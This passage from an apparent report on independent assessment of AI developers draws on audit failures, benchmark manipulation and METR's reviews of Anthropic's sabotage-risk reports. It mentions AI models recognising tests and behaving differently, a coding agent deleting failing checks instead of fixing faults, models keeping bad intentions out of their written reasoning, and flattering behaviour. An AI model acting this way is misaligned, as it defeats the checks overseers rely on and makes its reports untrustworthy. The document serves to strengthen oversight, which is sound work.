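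By 2020 the money had supposedly moved to two banks in the Philippines. DW's *Wirecard shares plunge as €1.9 billion goes missing* (2020) reported that EY refused to approve the 2019 accounts after finding what Wirecard called "spurious balance confirmations". The Philippine central bank then said that the money had never entered the country's financial system. EY said in its defence, quoted in DW's *Wirecard committed 'elaborate fraud' say auditors*, that several parties around the world had set out to deceive it. That may well be true, but auditors ask banks directly because clients sometimes lie.

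The parliamentary committee blamed EY and the finance minister for failures of oversight, according to Insurance Journal (2021). Rödl & Partner thought a systematic review of the warning signs could have led EY to dig further, but did not give a verdict on the audits as a whole. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new listed companies and similar clients. A Munich court declared Wirecard's 2017 and 2018 accounts void. According to BTW Media, the court didn't need to decide whether anyone had forged the bank confirmations.

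When a company gives its American auditors an electronic document that it received from an outside source, the PCAOB (2025) requires the auditors to find out where the document came from and how the company handled it. They must also test whether the company changed the document, or test the controls that should prevent such changes. The rule applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025.

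Even a direct request can reach the wrong person if the company supplies the address. According to Fortune, Parmalat, an Italian food company that collapsed in 2003, had its auditors send a confirmation request to an address belonging to one of its own lawyers. An assessor who wants a developer's cloud bill should look up the provider's contact details herself.

### The Facebook privacy assessments

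In 2011 Facebook settled charges by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that it had deceived users about their privacy. The resulting order required an assessment every two years by a qualified, independent outsider. Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC and paid it to do the assessments.

According to the letter that Facebook (2013) sent to the FTC with the report, a PwC team of 13 spent 15 weeks at the company's headquarters and held more than 65 meetings for the first assessment. But PwC formally examined a statement called "Management's Assertion", in which Facebook declared that its privacy controls worked. Facebook had also written the nine criteria, one of which was that it gave personal information to app developers only for stated purposes and with the user's consent.

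The public version of the report hides the details of PwC's tests, so readers can't tell how often PwC checked a control for itself and how often it accepted an explanation. The visible pages list PwC's methods as inquiry, observation and inspection. They don't mention confirmation from outsiders, such as the app developers who received the data.

MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* reports that PwC reached the same favourable conclusion about Facebook three times. Meanwhile, a personality-quiz app had collected data on as many as 87 million people, mostly in 2014, and its developer had passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. PwC's report on February 2015 to February 2017 still found that Facebook's controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness". This conclusion was "based upon" the privacy programme described in Management's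 Assertion, according to Engadget's *FTC-mandated audit cleared Facebook's privacy policies in 2017* (2018).

Facebook's executives learned about Cambridge Analytica in December 2015, ten months into that period. CBS News could not tell from the report whether the executives had informed PwC. If they hadn't, PwC was depending on the company to volunteer its worst incident, and if they had, PwC didn't think it serious enough to change the conclusion. PwC might have found the problem independently by picking 50 apps at random and asking their developers what they had done with the data, though a dishonest developer could have lied.

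The public learned even this much only after the scandal broke, when EPIC (2018), a privacy group, obtained a censored copy of the 2017 report through a freedom-of-information request.

In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty and accept a stricter order. The FTC must now approve the assessor and can remove it. In its announcement, the FTC said the assessor must do its own fact-gathering, sampling and testing, and may not rely primarily on management's assertions. The order also forbids Facebook from misleading the assessor. According to Facebook's own account, *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* (Protti, 2021), the first report went to the FTC, the Justice Department and an independent privacy committee of the board.

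Facebook still pays the assessor, but the new rules may have helped. In 2023 the FTC disclosed that the new assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme, whereas PwC's overall conclusion had always been favourable. The programme had changed a great deal by then, so the new rules may not fully explain the difference.

### Tamper-evident logs

A developer's logs normally count as company documents, because its staff can edit them. A tamper-evident log makes later edits detectable. For each entry, a computer calculates a short code, called a hash, from the entry's text and the previous entry's hash. If someone changes a single letter in an entry, that entry's hash changes, and so does every hash after it.

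The company sends the latest hash to an outsider, perhaps every hour. When the assessor reads the log months later, she recalculates the chain and compares the result with the outsider's copies. A mismatch means somebody has altered, removed or inserted an entry. The outsider doesn't need to see the log, because the hash doesn't reveal the text. Without the outsider's copies the method would be almost useless, since the company could edit an entry and recalculate the whole chain.

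The technique is well established. Web browsers use a related one, Certificate Transparency, to make it hard to secretly issue a false identity certificate for a bank's website.

A tamper-evident log can't show that an entry was true when someone wrote it. If a manager records a review that never took place, the log preserves the false entry. It also can't reveal an event that nobody recorded, such as the actions of an AI agent on a server that isn't connected to the log, so the assessor still needs to check that the log is complete. The developer has to keep its agents from controlling the software that logs them. The main benefit of the log is that a dishonest company must falsify an entry when it writes it, before it knows what the assessor will ask.

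### Unannounced visits and separate interviews

The PCAOB says that observation shows only what happens while the auditor is present, and that people may behave differently when they are being watched. An unannounced visit reduces the second problem because the company has no time to prepare, but PIP's certifier never made one.

The assessor might visit an AI developer and ask an engineer to list every running model while she watches. If she has a permanent read-only account, she can do much the same from her own desk without warning. During a visit, the company could stall her at reception. Security staff have good reasons to check visitors, so the contract should limit the delay to an hour or two, and she should report any longer one.

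An assessor can use interviews to decide where to look next. She could ask the manager in charge of releases and two engineers, separately, to describe the last model that failed its safety review. If they describe different events, at least one of them is mistaken or lying. If none of them can remember a model failing, the review may be a formality.

An assessor learns much less from interviews when everyone agrees than when their accounts conflict. EY asked Wirecard's executives, supervisory board, internal auditors and head of accounting about the risk of fraud, and they rated it low. The people PwC met at Facebook included the executives who ran the privacy programme. An assessor should choose her own interviewees from a full staff list, include some former employees, and speak to each person alone. Staff can still rehearse their answers, and an honest engineer may not know what another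 team did.

### Whistleblowers

People inside a company can point to evidence that an outsider wouldn't know to ask for. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners reported in 2024 that tips uncovered 43% of the roughly 1,900 workplace frauds in its study, and external auditors 3%. The difference is large, though most of those cases were much simpler than hiding a dangerous AI model.

A tip helps only if somebody follows it up well. Wirecard's auditor, EY, received whistleblower allegations about the company in 2016. EY's forensic team investigated, but EY still approved that year's accounts. Pav Gill, a Wirecard lawyer in Singapore, later gave documents to the Financial Times, which began publishing its findings in January 2019. Germany's financial regulator responded by banning bets against Wirecard's shares for two months and filing a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's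 journalists.

Employees who speak to an assessor also need protection. OpenAI's exit paperwork once let it cancel the vested equity of departing employees who refused to promise not to criticise the company. It dropped those terms in May 2024 after the news site Vox exposed them. As passed in 2025, California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report a catastrophic risk to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or managers and colleagues with the power to act, but it doesn't list private assessors. The assessment contract should therefore forbid retaliation against anyone who speaks to the assessor and release staff from confidentiality agreements when they do.

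Legal protection can't hide who made a report. If only four people knew about a skipped review, managers can probably guess who reported it. A whistleblower may also hold a grudge or misunderstand what she saw, so an assessor should treat a tip as a reason to look for other evidence. The assessor can protect the source by asking for the suspicious record along with 60 others drawn at random. An assessor can infer very little from an absence of tips, because staff may be content, frightened or unaware that anything is wrong.

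## Testing models so that the developer cannot shape the result

Records document a company's conduct, but finding out how its model behaves requires testing. Even an accurately reported score can mislead, because the developer may have submitted a different model from the one people use or seen the questions beforehand, or the model may behave differently during a test than in ordinary use.

### Testing the wrong item

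In June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people. The flames spread mainly through cladding panels made by Arconic. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry, which reported in September 2024, blamed "systematic dishonesty" by the firms that made and sold the cladding and insulation.

Arconic's panels had a polyethylene core between two sheets of aluminium. Builders could rivet them flat to a frame, or have them folded into "cassettes" that hung on rails. From early 2005 Arconic had test data showing that the cassettes burned far more dangerously than the riveted panels. It kept this from the certifier, the British Board of Agrément, whose 2008 certificate did not distinguish between the two forms. The panels used on Grenfell Tower were cassettes. *The testing and marketing of key products*, the volume of the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's report (2024) that covers these tests,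 describes a 2006 email in which Arconic's British sales representative admitted that the company had given customers certificates for other products to see if that would keep them happy.

Celotex, which made the main insulation, had its foam tested in May 2014 as part of a complete wall. The wall passed because it also contained fire-resistant boards in critical places, but the testing laboratory left the boards out of its report. A competitor, Kingspan, relied for years on a 2005 test of a product whose composition it changed in 2006. When Kingspan tested again, it used modified or trial versions instead of the insulation it was selling.

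These walls did pass, but builders were putting up different ones. An assessor can prevent most such substitutions by taking the sample herself from the factory or a building site. The certifier also needed to be firmer. It repeatedly asked Arconic for new information, received none, and renewed the certificate anyway.

Something similar happened in AI in April 2025, when Meta released a model called Llama 4 Maverick. Meta advertised the model's score of 1417, which put it second on LMArena, a public ranking in which users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. But Interconnects' *Llama 4* pointed out that, by Meta's own account, the score came from an "experimental chat version" that Meta had not released. When LMArena ranked the released model, it came 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

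LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The experimental version tended to write longer answers with more formatting and many emoticons. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said it was changing its rules and that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

The fall from 2nd to 32nd looks worse than it was, because neighbouring models often have very similar scores. Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, and it denied training on test questions. But Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He also said he had barely been involved in Meta's language models since the first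 Llama, so he may not have known this first-hand.

### Publishing the best of many attempts

A developer can also test many versions in private and publish only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million comparisons from LMArena, then known as Chatbot Arena, and found that Meta had tested 27 private versions before Llama 4, or 43 counting the separate ranking for models that read images. Google had tested ten, and neither company had to publish the scores it disliked.

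This inflates the published score because every score depends partly on which users happen to vote. The researchers submitted one of their own models twice under different names. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Arena's *Our response* objects that the gap between the identical models is ordinary chance because their error ranges overlap. That is true, but a company allowed to keep its best score benefits from such chance differences. The two sides also disagree about the size of the benefit, and the paper's simulation does not settle it, because the text gives the gain as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena says these figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions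 differ. It puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes, and says the gain fades as new votes come in.

A rough calculation suggests that the two sides' estimates are closer than they sound. Scores in the experiment had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points too high. More votes would halve the margin and therefore the gain, to about 10 points, which is close to Arena's figure. Both sides have a stake in the result. Several Cohere employees co-wrote the paper, and Cohere competes on the ranking, while Arena is defending its own product.

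Arena adds that private testing helps companies find their best model. That is a fair defence for a popularity ranking, but the same practice would ruin a safety test. Suppose a model that ought to fail has a 10% chance of passing by luck. If the results are independent, a company that tests 27 equally bad versions has a 94% chance of getting at least one pass (1 − 0.9²⁷).

The remedy is to register each version before testing it and to publish the number of attempts with the result. Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit private testing, perhaps to three versions at a time. Arena made a weaker promise, which was to mark a score "provisional" if the company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, and to keep that label until the released model had received 2,000 fresh votes.

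### Knowing the questions in advance

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems written by Epoch AI, a research group, to measure what AI can do. Epoch announced it in November 2024 and kept the problems private so that companies couldn't train on them. On 20 December, OpenAI unveiled o3, a model that scored just over 25%, when earlier models had scored less than 2% (Fortune, 2025). The same day, a new version of Epoch's paper thanked OpenAI for its support.

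It did not mention that OpenAI could see the problems. OpenAI's access became public in January 2025, after a contractor complained in an online post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known who was paying. Epoch had told them not to use email or shared online editors, to keep the problems secret.

Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, replied that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding or OpenAI's access until around the launch of o3. He apologised and said Epoch should have negotiated harder. He also said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. One of the contributing mathematicians asked how anyone could check that.

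Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had the statements and solutions for 250 of them and would get only the statements for the other 50. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Epoch had asked for permission to name OpenAI before the November announcement but received it only ahead of the o3 launch. It also conceded that the contract had never stopped it from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was the sponsor.

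The 50 reserved problems were meant to let Epoch check OpenAI's results independently, but they weren't ready when OpenAI announced its score. Besiroglu's reply had described the reserved set as if it existed, while Epoch's lead mathematician said it was still in development. He believed OpenAI's score of 25% was genuine but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it yet. The released o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. The lower score doesn't show that OpenAI had trained on the problems, because the released model differed from the one OpenAI had demonstrated in December, Epoch used a larger set of problems, and OpenAI may have given its model more computing power.

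A company can benefit from seeing a test without training on it. If its engineers have ten candidate models and keep the one that scores best on FrontierMath, they are fitting their choice to the test, and a promise not to train on it wouldn't prohibit this.

Later results give some reassurance. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI had solutions to 237 of the 290 problems in the main set. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of those and 42% of the other 53, as one would expect if OpenAI had an unfair advantage. But on Tier 4, a harder set, the model solved 25% of the 28 problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the 20 OpenAI couldn't. Neither difference was statistically significant. With only 53 reserved problems, the main set would have needed a gap of about 15 percentage points to make chance an unlikely explanation.

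Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the benchmark's own page, now discloses the funding and OpenAI's access. It also records a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4, according to QbitAI, so the benchmark can no longer distinguish between the best models.

A public ranking can also give companies questions to train on. Singh and colleagues note that a developer that runs its own model for Arena receives every question users put to it, and they estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the questions. They also trained a model on different mixtures of data. When Arena data made up 70% of the mixture, the model won 49.9% of its comparisons on a related test called ArenaHard, up from 23.5% with none, but it improved little on other tasks. Arena replies that ArenaHard has only 500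 fixed questions, which an AI marks. The experiment shows that training on similar questions can double a test score, but it can't show how much any company gained on Arena itself.

### Behaving differently during the test

From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in America with software that detected official emissions tests. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the software switched the pollution controls fully on only during the test, and in normal driving the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The software detected a test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, since nobody steers a car running on rollers in a laboratory.

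The Environmental Protection Agency's checks had missed the problem. Researchers at West Virginia University came across it while working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit. They put measuring equipment into three diesel cars and drove them along five Californian routes (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*). One car emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third was mostly within the limit, except on a hilly route.

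The two dirtiest cars had also gone through the standard test in the state regulator's laboratory, where they emitted about half the limit or less. These laboratory results would have raised no suspicion on their own, but they made it hard for Volkswagen to blame the road results on hills and traffic.

The report did not name the cars or accuse anyone of cheating. *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (WVU Today, 2015) later identified both as Volkswagens. According to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, the regulators investigated and demanded an explanation, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted what it had done. It later agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty. The university received about $69,000 for the study, according to a conference presentation by Carder, Besch and colleagues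 (2016).

Like Volkswagen's emissions software, AI models can recognise when they are being tested, as Apollo Research's 2026 test of GPT-5.5 showed. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to cheat, but a model might learn to cheat during training without anyone intending it.

An assessor can compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real work, as a road test does for a car. Suppose a coding agent deletes a failing check instead of fixing the fault in 1% of her test tasks. She then reads a random sample of the company's own logs and finds the same behaviour in 5% of similar tasks. The tasks may differ in some way she hasn't noticed, but she can now ask the company why the rates differ. She can also build her tests from real projects, with the same untidy files and vague instructions, so that the model has fewer clues that it is being tested.

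### Building a test that is hard to game

Suppose an assessor wants to know how often a model's safeguards stop it from helping with cyberattacks.

The assessor begins by writing her own questions, or hiring people with no ties to the developer to write them. If she has 400, she can split them at random into two sets of 200, so that neither is likely to be much easier. She gives the developer one set with the answers and keeps the other secret. The developer can then point out mistakes and see what kind of test to expect. If its model does much better on the shared set, the developer has probably trained the model on those questions or tuned its safeguards to them. With 200 questions in each set, the gap must be at least about 10 percentage points for her to confidently distinguish it from chance.

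Good test questions are expensive. One participant in the FrontierMath discussion estimated that the benchmark cost between $400,000 and $2 million, which helps explain why Epoch looked for a sponsor. The secret set also needs independent reviewers, because the developer can't point out mistakes in questions it hasn't seen.

Next she marks every file with a canary, a long random code that appears nowhere else. To check later whether a new model has trained on the file, she compares the probability the model gives to the true code with the probabilities it gives to 999 similar codes that she never released. If the model has not trained on the file, the true code would get the highest probability by chance only one time in a thousand. She needs grey-box access to see these probabilities.

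Markers are best at catching accidental leaks. Parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of tests released with a marker, still got into GPT-4's training data. OpenAI disclosed this in 2023 and left the tests out of its results. A company that wanted to cheat could delete the marker and keep the questions. A published marker can also appear on web pages that discuss it, so a model may reproduce the marker without having been trained on the test. Using a different secret marker for each company avoids these false alarms and shows where a leak began. The tester could also plant a few arbitrary wrong answers in the shared answer key. A model that gives the same wrong answers was very likely trained on the key.

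The assessor's test questions are no longer secret once she sends them to a model on the developer's computers, so the contract should forbid the company to store them, read them or train on them. Companies normally keep some inputs to catch criminals, and they look for questions about cyberattacks, so her account needs an exemption. Since she can't easily verify that the company has deleted anything, it is safer to treat each question she sends as used up and hold some back for next year. Running the model in a secure enclave would solve the problem properly.

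An assessor also needs to know whether the public gets the same model she was given to test. Consumer Reports, an American magazine, buys the cars it tests anonymously from ordinary dealers. An assessor can similarly open ordinary accounts through people the company doesn't know and repeat a random selection of her questions. If the official version refuses 95% of 200 harmful requests and the public version refuses 85% of 200, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

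The company may close an account that is used to ask repeatedly about cyberattacks, and some developers check customers' identities before they allow access to certain models. The company's terms of use may also forbid such testing. The contract should permit a number of undisclosed accounts in advance, and a neutral lawyer should hold the list. Even then, assessors who buy access anonymously can test only the public product, and mostly its safeguards.

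The assessor also has to repeat the tests, because models change. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, and withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter users and endorse bad ideas. Any assessment from March would have described a model that behaved differently. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors specify the conditions under which their findings hold, and that the findings lapse automatically when those conditions change. They would combine automated checks of the public service with fuller reviews after a new release or a serious incident. A weekly run of 50 questions would reveal a large change with little effort, provided the assessor keeps replacing the questions.

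### Proving that the tested model is the deployed one

Anonymous purchase can suggest that a company has switched models, but it can't prove that it hasn't. Three technical methods come closer to proof.

| Method | What it proves | What the assessor must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic fingerprint | Two sets of weights are identical | That the servers answering customers use those weights |
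| Attestation by secure hardware | A particular machine is running particular software and weights | The chip, its maker, and whoever has physical access to it |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A particular answer came from particular weights | The mathematics, and that the answers customers get carry such proofs |

A fingerprint is a hash, the same kind of short code that makes a log tamper-evident. The assessor calculates it from the weights of the model she tests. Months later she calculates it again from the weights on a live server and compares the two codes. An ordinary computer can fingerprint a terabyte of weights in well under an hour. The method is already routine for models that anyone can download, and in 2025 an industry group that includes Google and Nvidia released a common way of signing them.

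If the company controls the server, an employee could calculate the fingerprint from the approved file while customers' questions went to another model. The assessor should therefore choose the server herself, at short notice, and watch the calculation. Fingerprints can also be too strict, because companies often round a model's weights to make it cheaper to run, and rounding changes the fingerprint completely. She should ask for a list of every version in service and test the rounded ones too. The fingerprint of the weights also leaves out the filters and standing instructions around the model, which can change its behaviour just as much, so those files need their own fingerprints.

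An assessor who can't inspect a company's servers can still test whether its answers differ statistically from those of a trusted copy of the model, if she has one. Irena Gao and colleagues at Stanford University did this in 2024 with 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models. Eleven of them gave answers that differed detectably from those of the models Meta had released. Some of the companies may only have been rounding the weights to save money, but their customers couldn't have known that.

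Attestation lets an assessor check which model a server is running without relying on the company's staff to calculate the model's fingerprint. Some modern chips contain a secret key built in by the manufacturer. When the machine starts, the chip measures the software the machine loads, and that software can fingerprint the model's weights. The chip signs the result with its key, and the assessor checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. If every server had to produce such a signature before it could receive customers' questions, the company couldn't secretly substitute another model.

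The computing overhead is fairly low. In a 2024 benchmark of Nvidia's H100 chips in their secure mode, most typical language-model queries slowed down by less than 7%, and large models hardly slowed down at all. Apple already uses attestation for its cloud AI service, where a customer's phone sends data to a server only after verifying that it is running published software. A few small firms sell access to open-weight models on a similar basis. The published trials on private frontier models, such as OpenMined's work with Anthropic and the AI Security Institute, are much smaller.

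Attestation is vulnerable because the company under assessment owns the machines. In October 2025 academic researchers described an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from servers with recent Intel and AMD processors. They could then forge attestations, including those for Nvidia's AI chips. The attack requires physical access to the server, which a developer or its cloud provider has. Attestation therefore protects well against a careless company or a few dishonest employees, but less well against a company determined to cheat. Seals, cameras and surprise inspections of the data centre would help.

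A zero-knowledge proof can show which model produced an answer without relying on a trusted chip. The developer publishes a commitment to its weights, a code that fixes them without revealing them. Each time the model answers a question, the developer's computer produces a mathematical proof that the answer came from running the committed weights on that question. Anyone can check the proof in seconds, and doing so reveals nothing else about the weights. If the assessor has tested the model behind the same commitment, she knows that the answer came from the model she tested.

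Producing the proof is slow. In 2024 a system called zkLLM took up to 15 minutes to prove a single run of a model with 13 billion parameters, a run that normally takes less than a second. Frontier models are far larger, and a long answer requires many runs. Researchers and start-ups have mainly tried the technique on small or open-weight models. Tobin South and colleagues showed in 2024 how a developer could attach such proofs to its published test scores. This is more practical than proving every answer, but it doesn't show that customers get the model that was tested.

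In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues judged that zero-knowledge proofs and secure enclaves would probably have to become more efficient on large computations before anyone could rely on them at scale. No published trial appears to have covered a frontier developer's whole public service.

An assessor can get much of the benefit sooner by recomputing a small sample. The company must have recorded which version of the model gave each answer and the random choices made in generating it. The assessor picks some answers from her anonymous accounts, where she already knows what the customer saw, and has the company rerun those questions in front of her on the weights she fingerprinted. Small rounding differences between machines can still change a few words, so she should check how probable the original answer is under the tested model rather than require an exact match. If the tested model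 would almost never have produced that answer, the company has to explain where the answer came from.

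## Reporting findings and acting on them

Most people who rely on an assessment will read only its conclusion. "The model passed" could mean that ten people spent six months inside the company, or that two people asked the public chatbot some questions over a weekend. Readers can tell the difference only if the assessor describes what she did, what she couldn't do, and her ties to the company.

### What the report has to state

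Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to follow a standard structure that covers scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The assessor should also state her criteria, what evidence the company refused to give her, and her ties to the company.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a good example of this kind of disclosure. METR estimated how much faster Anthropic's models were improving than before. The details below come from Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

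| Item | What METR disclosed | What readers might otherwise assume |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Improvement on well-specified tasks, studied for eleven weeks by the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff | That the estimate covers everything the models do |
| Exclusions | Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities | That METR had checked this |
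| Evidence | About 15 interviews and internal data, most of the key parts redacted | That readers could check the estimate themselves |
| Conclusion | About twice the earlier rate, though 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise METR | That the figure is exact |
| Ties | No payment, but free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague reviewed that person's work | That there were none |

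METR was taking a measurement, so it had no pass mark to state. An audit report would need to state both a pass mark and an assurance level, such as AAL-1.

Test scores also need a margin of error. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), gives the example of a model that succeeds on 83 of 100 questions. Its success rate on similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 89%. If the criteria required a safeguard to stop 80% of attacks, stopping 83 of 100 test attacks would not show that it met the requirement.

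Disclosing a tie doesn't remove it. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers no, partly by quoting METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR. That may be right, but critics can make this argument because METR published the facts behind it.

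### The four conclusions

Financial auditors choose between four conclusions, which would work equally well for AI. The examples below use the earlier criterion that a developer's monitoring must catch all 59 harmful actions the assessor stages.

| Conclusion | When the assessor gives it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | She has enough evidence, and the company met the criteria in every important respect | *The monitoring met the criteria.* |
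| Qualified | There is a serious failure or gap in the evidence, but only in one area | *Except in the robotics team, whose agents ran without logs, the monitoring met the criteria.* |
| Adverse | The failures are serious and widespread | *The monitoring did not meet the criteria. It missed 18 of 59 staged actions, across four divisions.* |
| No opinion | Too much evidence is missing to judge | *The company replaced its monitoring system during our work and deleted the old logs. We give no conclusion.* |

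An assessor who doesn't want to fail a client may be tempted to compromise with a qualified conclusion. She should therefore say how much the exception covers, such as the share of the company's agents that the robotics team runs.

### Correcting facts without softening findings

The company should see a draft of the findings, because assessors make mistakes. If the assessor writes that the monitoring missed a staged action, and the company produces an alert that an engineer received ten minutes after the action, she must correct the finding. But she should refuse if the company asks her to replace "missed 18 of 59 actions" with "has opportunities to extend its coverage".

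A procedure that allows only the first kind of change could have four steps:

1. The assessor lodges a dated copy of her draft with her supervisor before the company sees it.
2. The company has ten working days to comment in writing. Each comment must identify a sentence, explain the error and attach evidence.
3. The assessor decides alone. She changes a conclusion only if the evidence would have led her to a different one in the first place.
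4. She publishes a list of the findings she removed or weakened, with her reasons. The company may publish a reply.

A company may also fix a fault after reading the draft. The final report should still record the fault, because a company that missed one problem may have missed others. METR handled this well when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. In March, METR (2026) published one review of the version it first received and another of Anthropic's revised version, and recommended that readers use the first review. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) lists every criticism that METR dropped from the second review, including two significant ones, so readers can judge whether METR was right to drop them.

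Anthropic also had the right to block METR's review entirely. It made METR reword one minor point to reveal less about how the model was trained, and METR says none of its major conclusions depended on the missing information. Anthropic let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if none had appeared. METR wants companies in future reviews to have only the right to redact. For its assessment of four developers in early 2026, METR let each company approve which of its unpublished evidence appeared in the public report, but gave none of them editorial control.

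### Vouching for what the company cuts

Some material has to stay secret. ISED's guide mentions test questions that describe how to make weapons, methods of getting round a model's safeguards, and questions that future models might train on. The guide suggests giving different amounts of detail to the public, to trusted bodies such as governments, and to the developer. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators.

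Everyone else needs somebody who has read the full text to say whether the cuts matter. METR did this in October 2025 for Anthropic's first sabotage report, which covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic gave METR the text with and without its cuts. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) answers four questions about them:

- What kind of information did Anthropic remove, and how much?
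- Do its public reasons hold up?
- Did it strike a fair balance between its own interests and the public's?
- Did any of the cuts affect METR's disagreements with the report?

METR found the cuts small, justified and clearly marked. It asked Anthropic to summarise one passage on how the company had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between models, and Anthropic added some detail.

The 2026 sabotage report had five redactions. METR accepted all of them but disagreed with two of the labels. One passage that Anthropic had marked as intellectual property was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. METR also thought that Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little harm. These are small complaints, but they suggest that METR didn't approve the redactions automatically.

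However, METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have included other facts it had shared only privately. A company doesn't need to redact an awkward fact if it never puts that fact in the report, so the reviewer should also say whether she knows of anything important that the report leaves out.

The assessment METR published in November 2026 was a harder case because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. METR could disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to take the main estimate largely on trust. METR acknowledged that this was less than ideal, and that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised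 redactions.

The same work showed why an outsider should compare the public and private versions. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic's public sentence may have been accurate, but it gave a different impression from the private text.

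When a company cuts this much, a second assessor would help by reading the full text and saying whether she reaches the same conclusion. Expiry dates on the cuts would also help, since a training method worth hiding today may be common knowledge in a year. Once a cut expired, the company would have to publish the passage or justify its secrecy again.

### What METR and Anthropic disagreed about

In each of the four reviews below, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but it found problems with the company's argument.

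| Published | Subject | METR's main objection |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | The models might hide bad intentions without ever writing them down in their reasoning |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | The model might behave well because it recognises tests, and there was little evidence of what it could not do |
| May 2026 | Opus 4.6 automating research | Anthropic's evidence was inadequate |
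| November 2026 | Newer models automating research | The models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold |

In the first review, Anthropic told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure could teach a model to keep bad intentions out of its reasoning, where people might see them. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its report.

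The May review, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), is the most critical of the company's evidence. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to show that Opus 4.6 could not do the work of its junior researchers. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", which covered any probability below 50%. Five employees initially gave other answers, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. It then reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold, but METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question.

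METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and months of public use without any credible sign of such automation. Anthropic would have passed an audit that required the risk to be low, but failed one that required the company's report to demonstrate this.

The November disagreement in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was about whether a model had crossed a threshold that Anthropic had set for itself. Anthropic can also change the threshold, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated one for automated AI research among the recent changes to its policy. An assessor should therefore say which version of a threshold she applied, and whether the model would have crossed the previous one.

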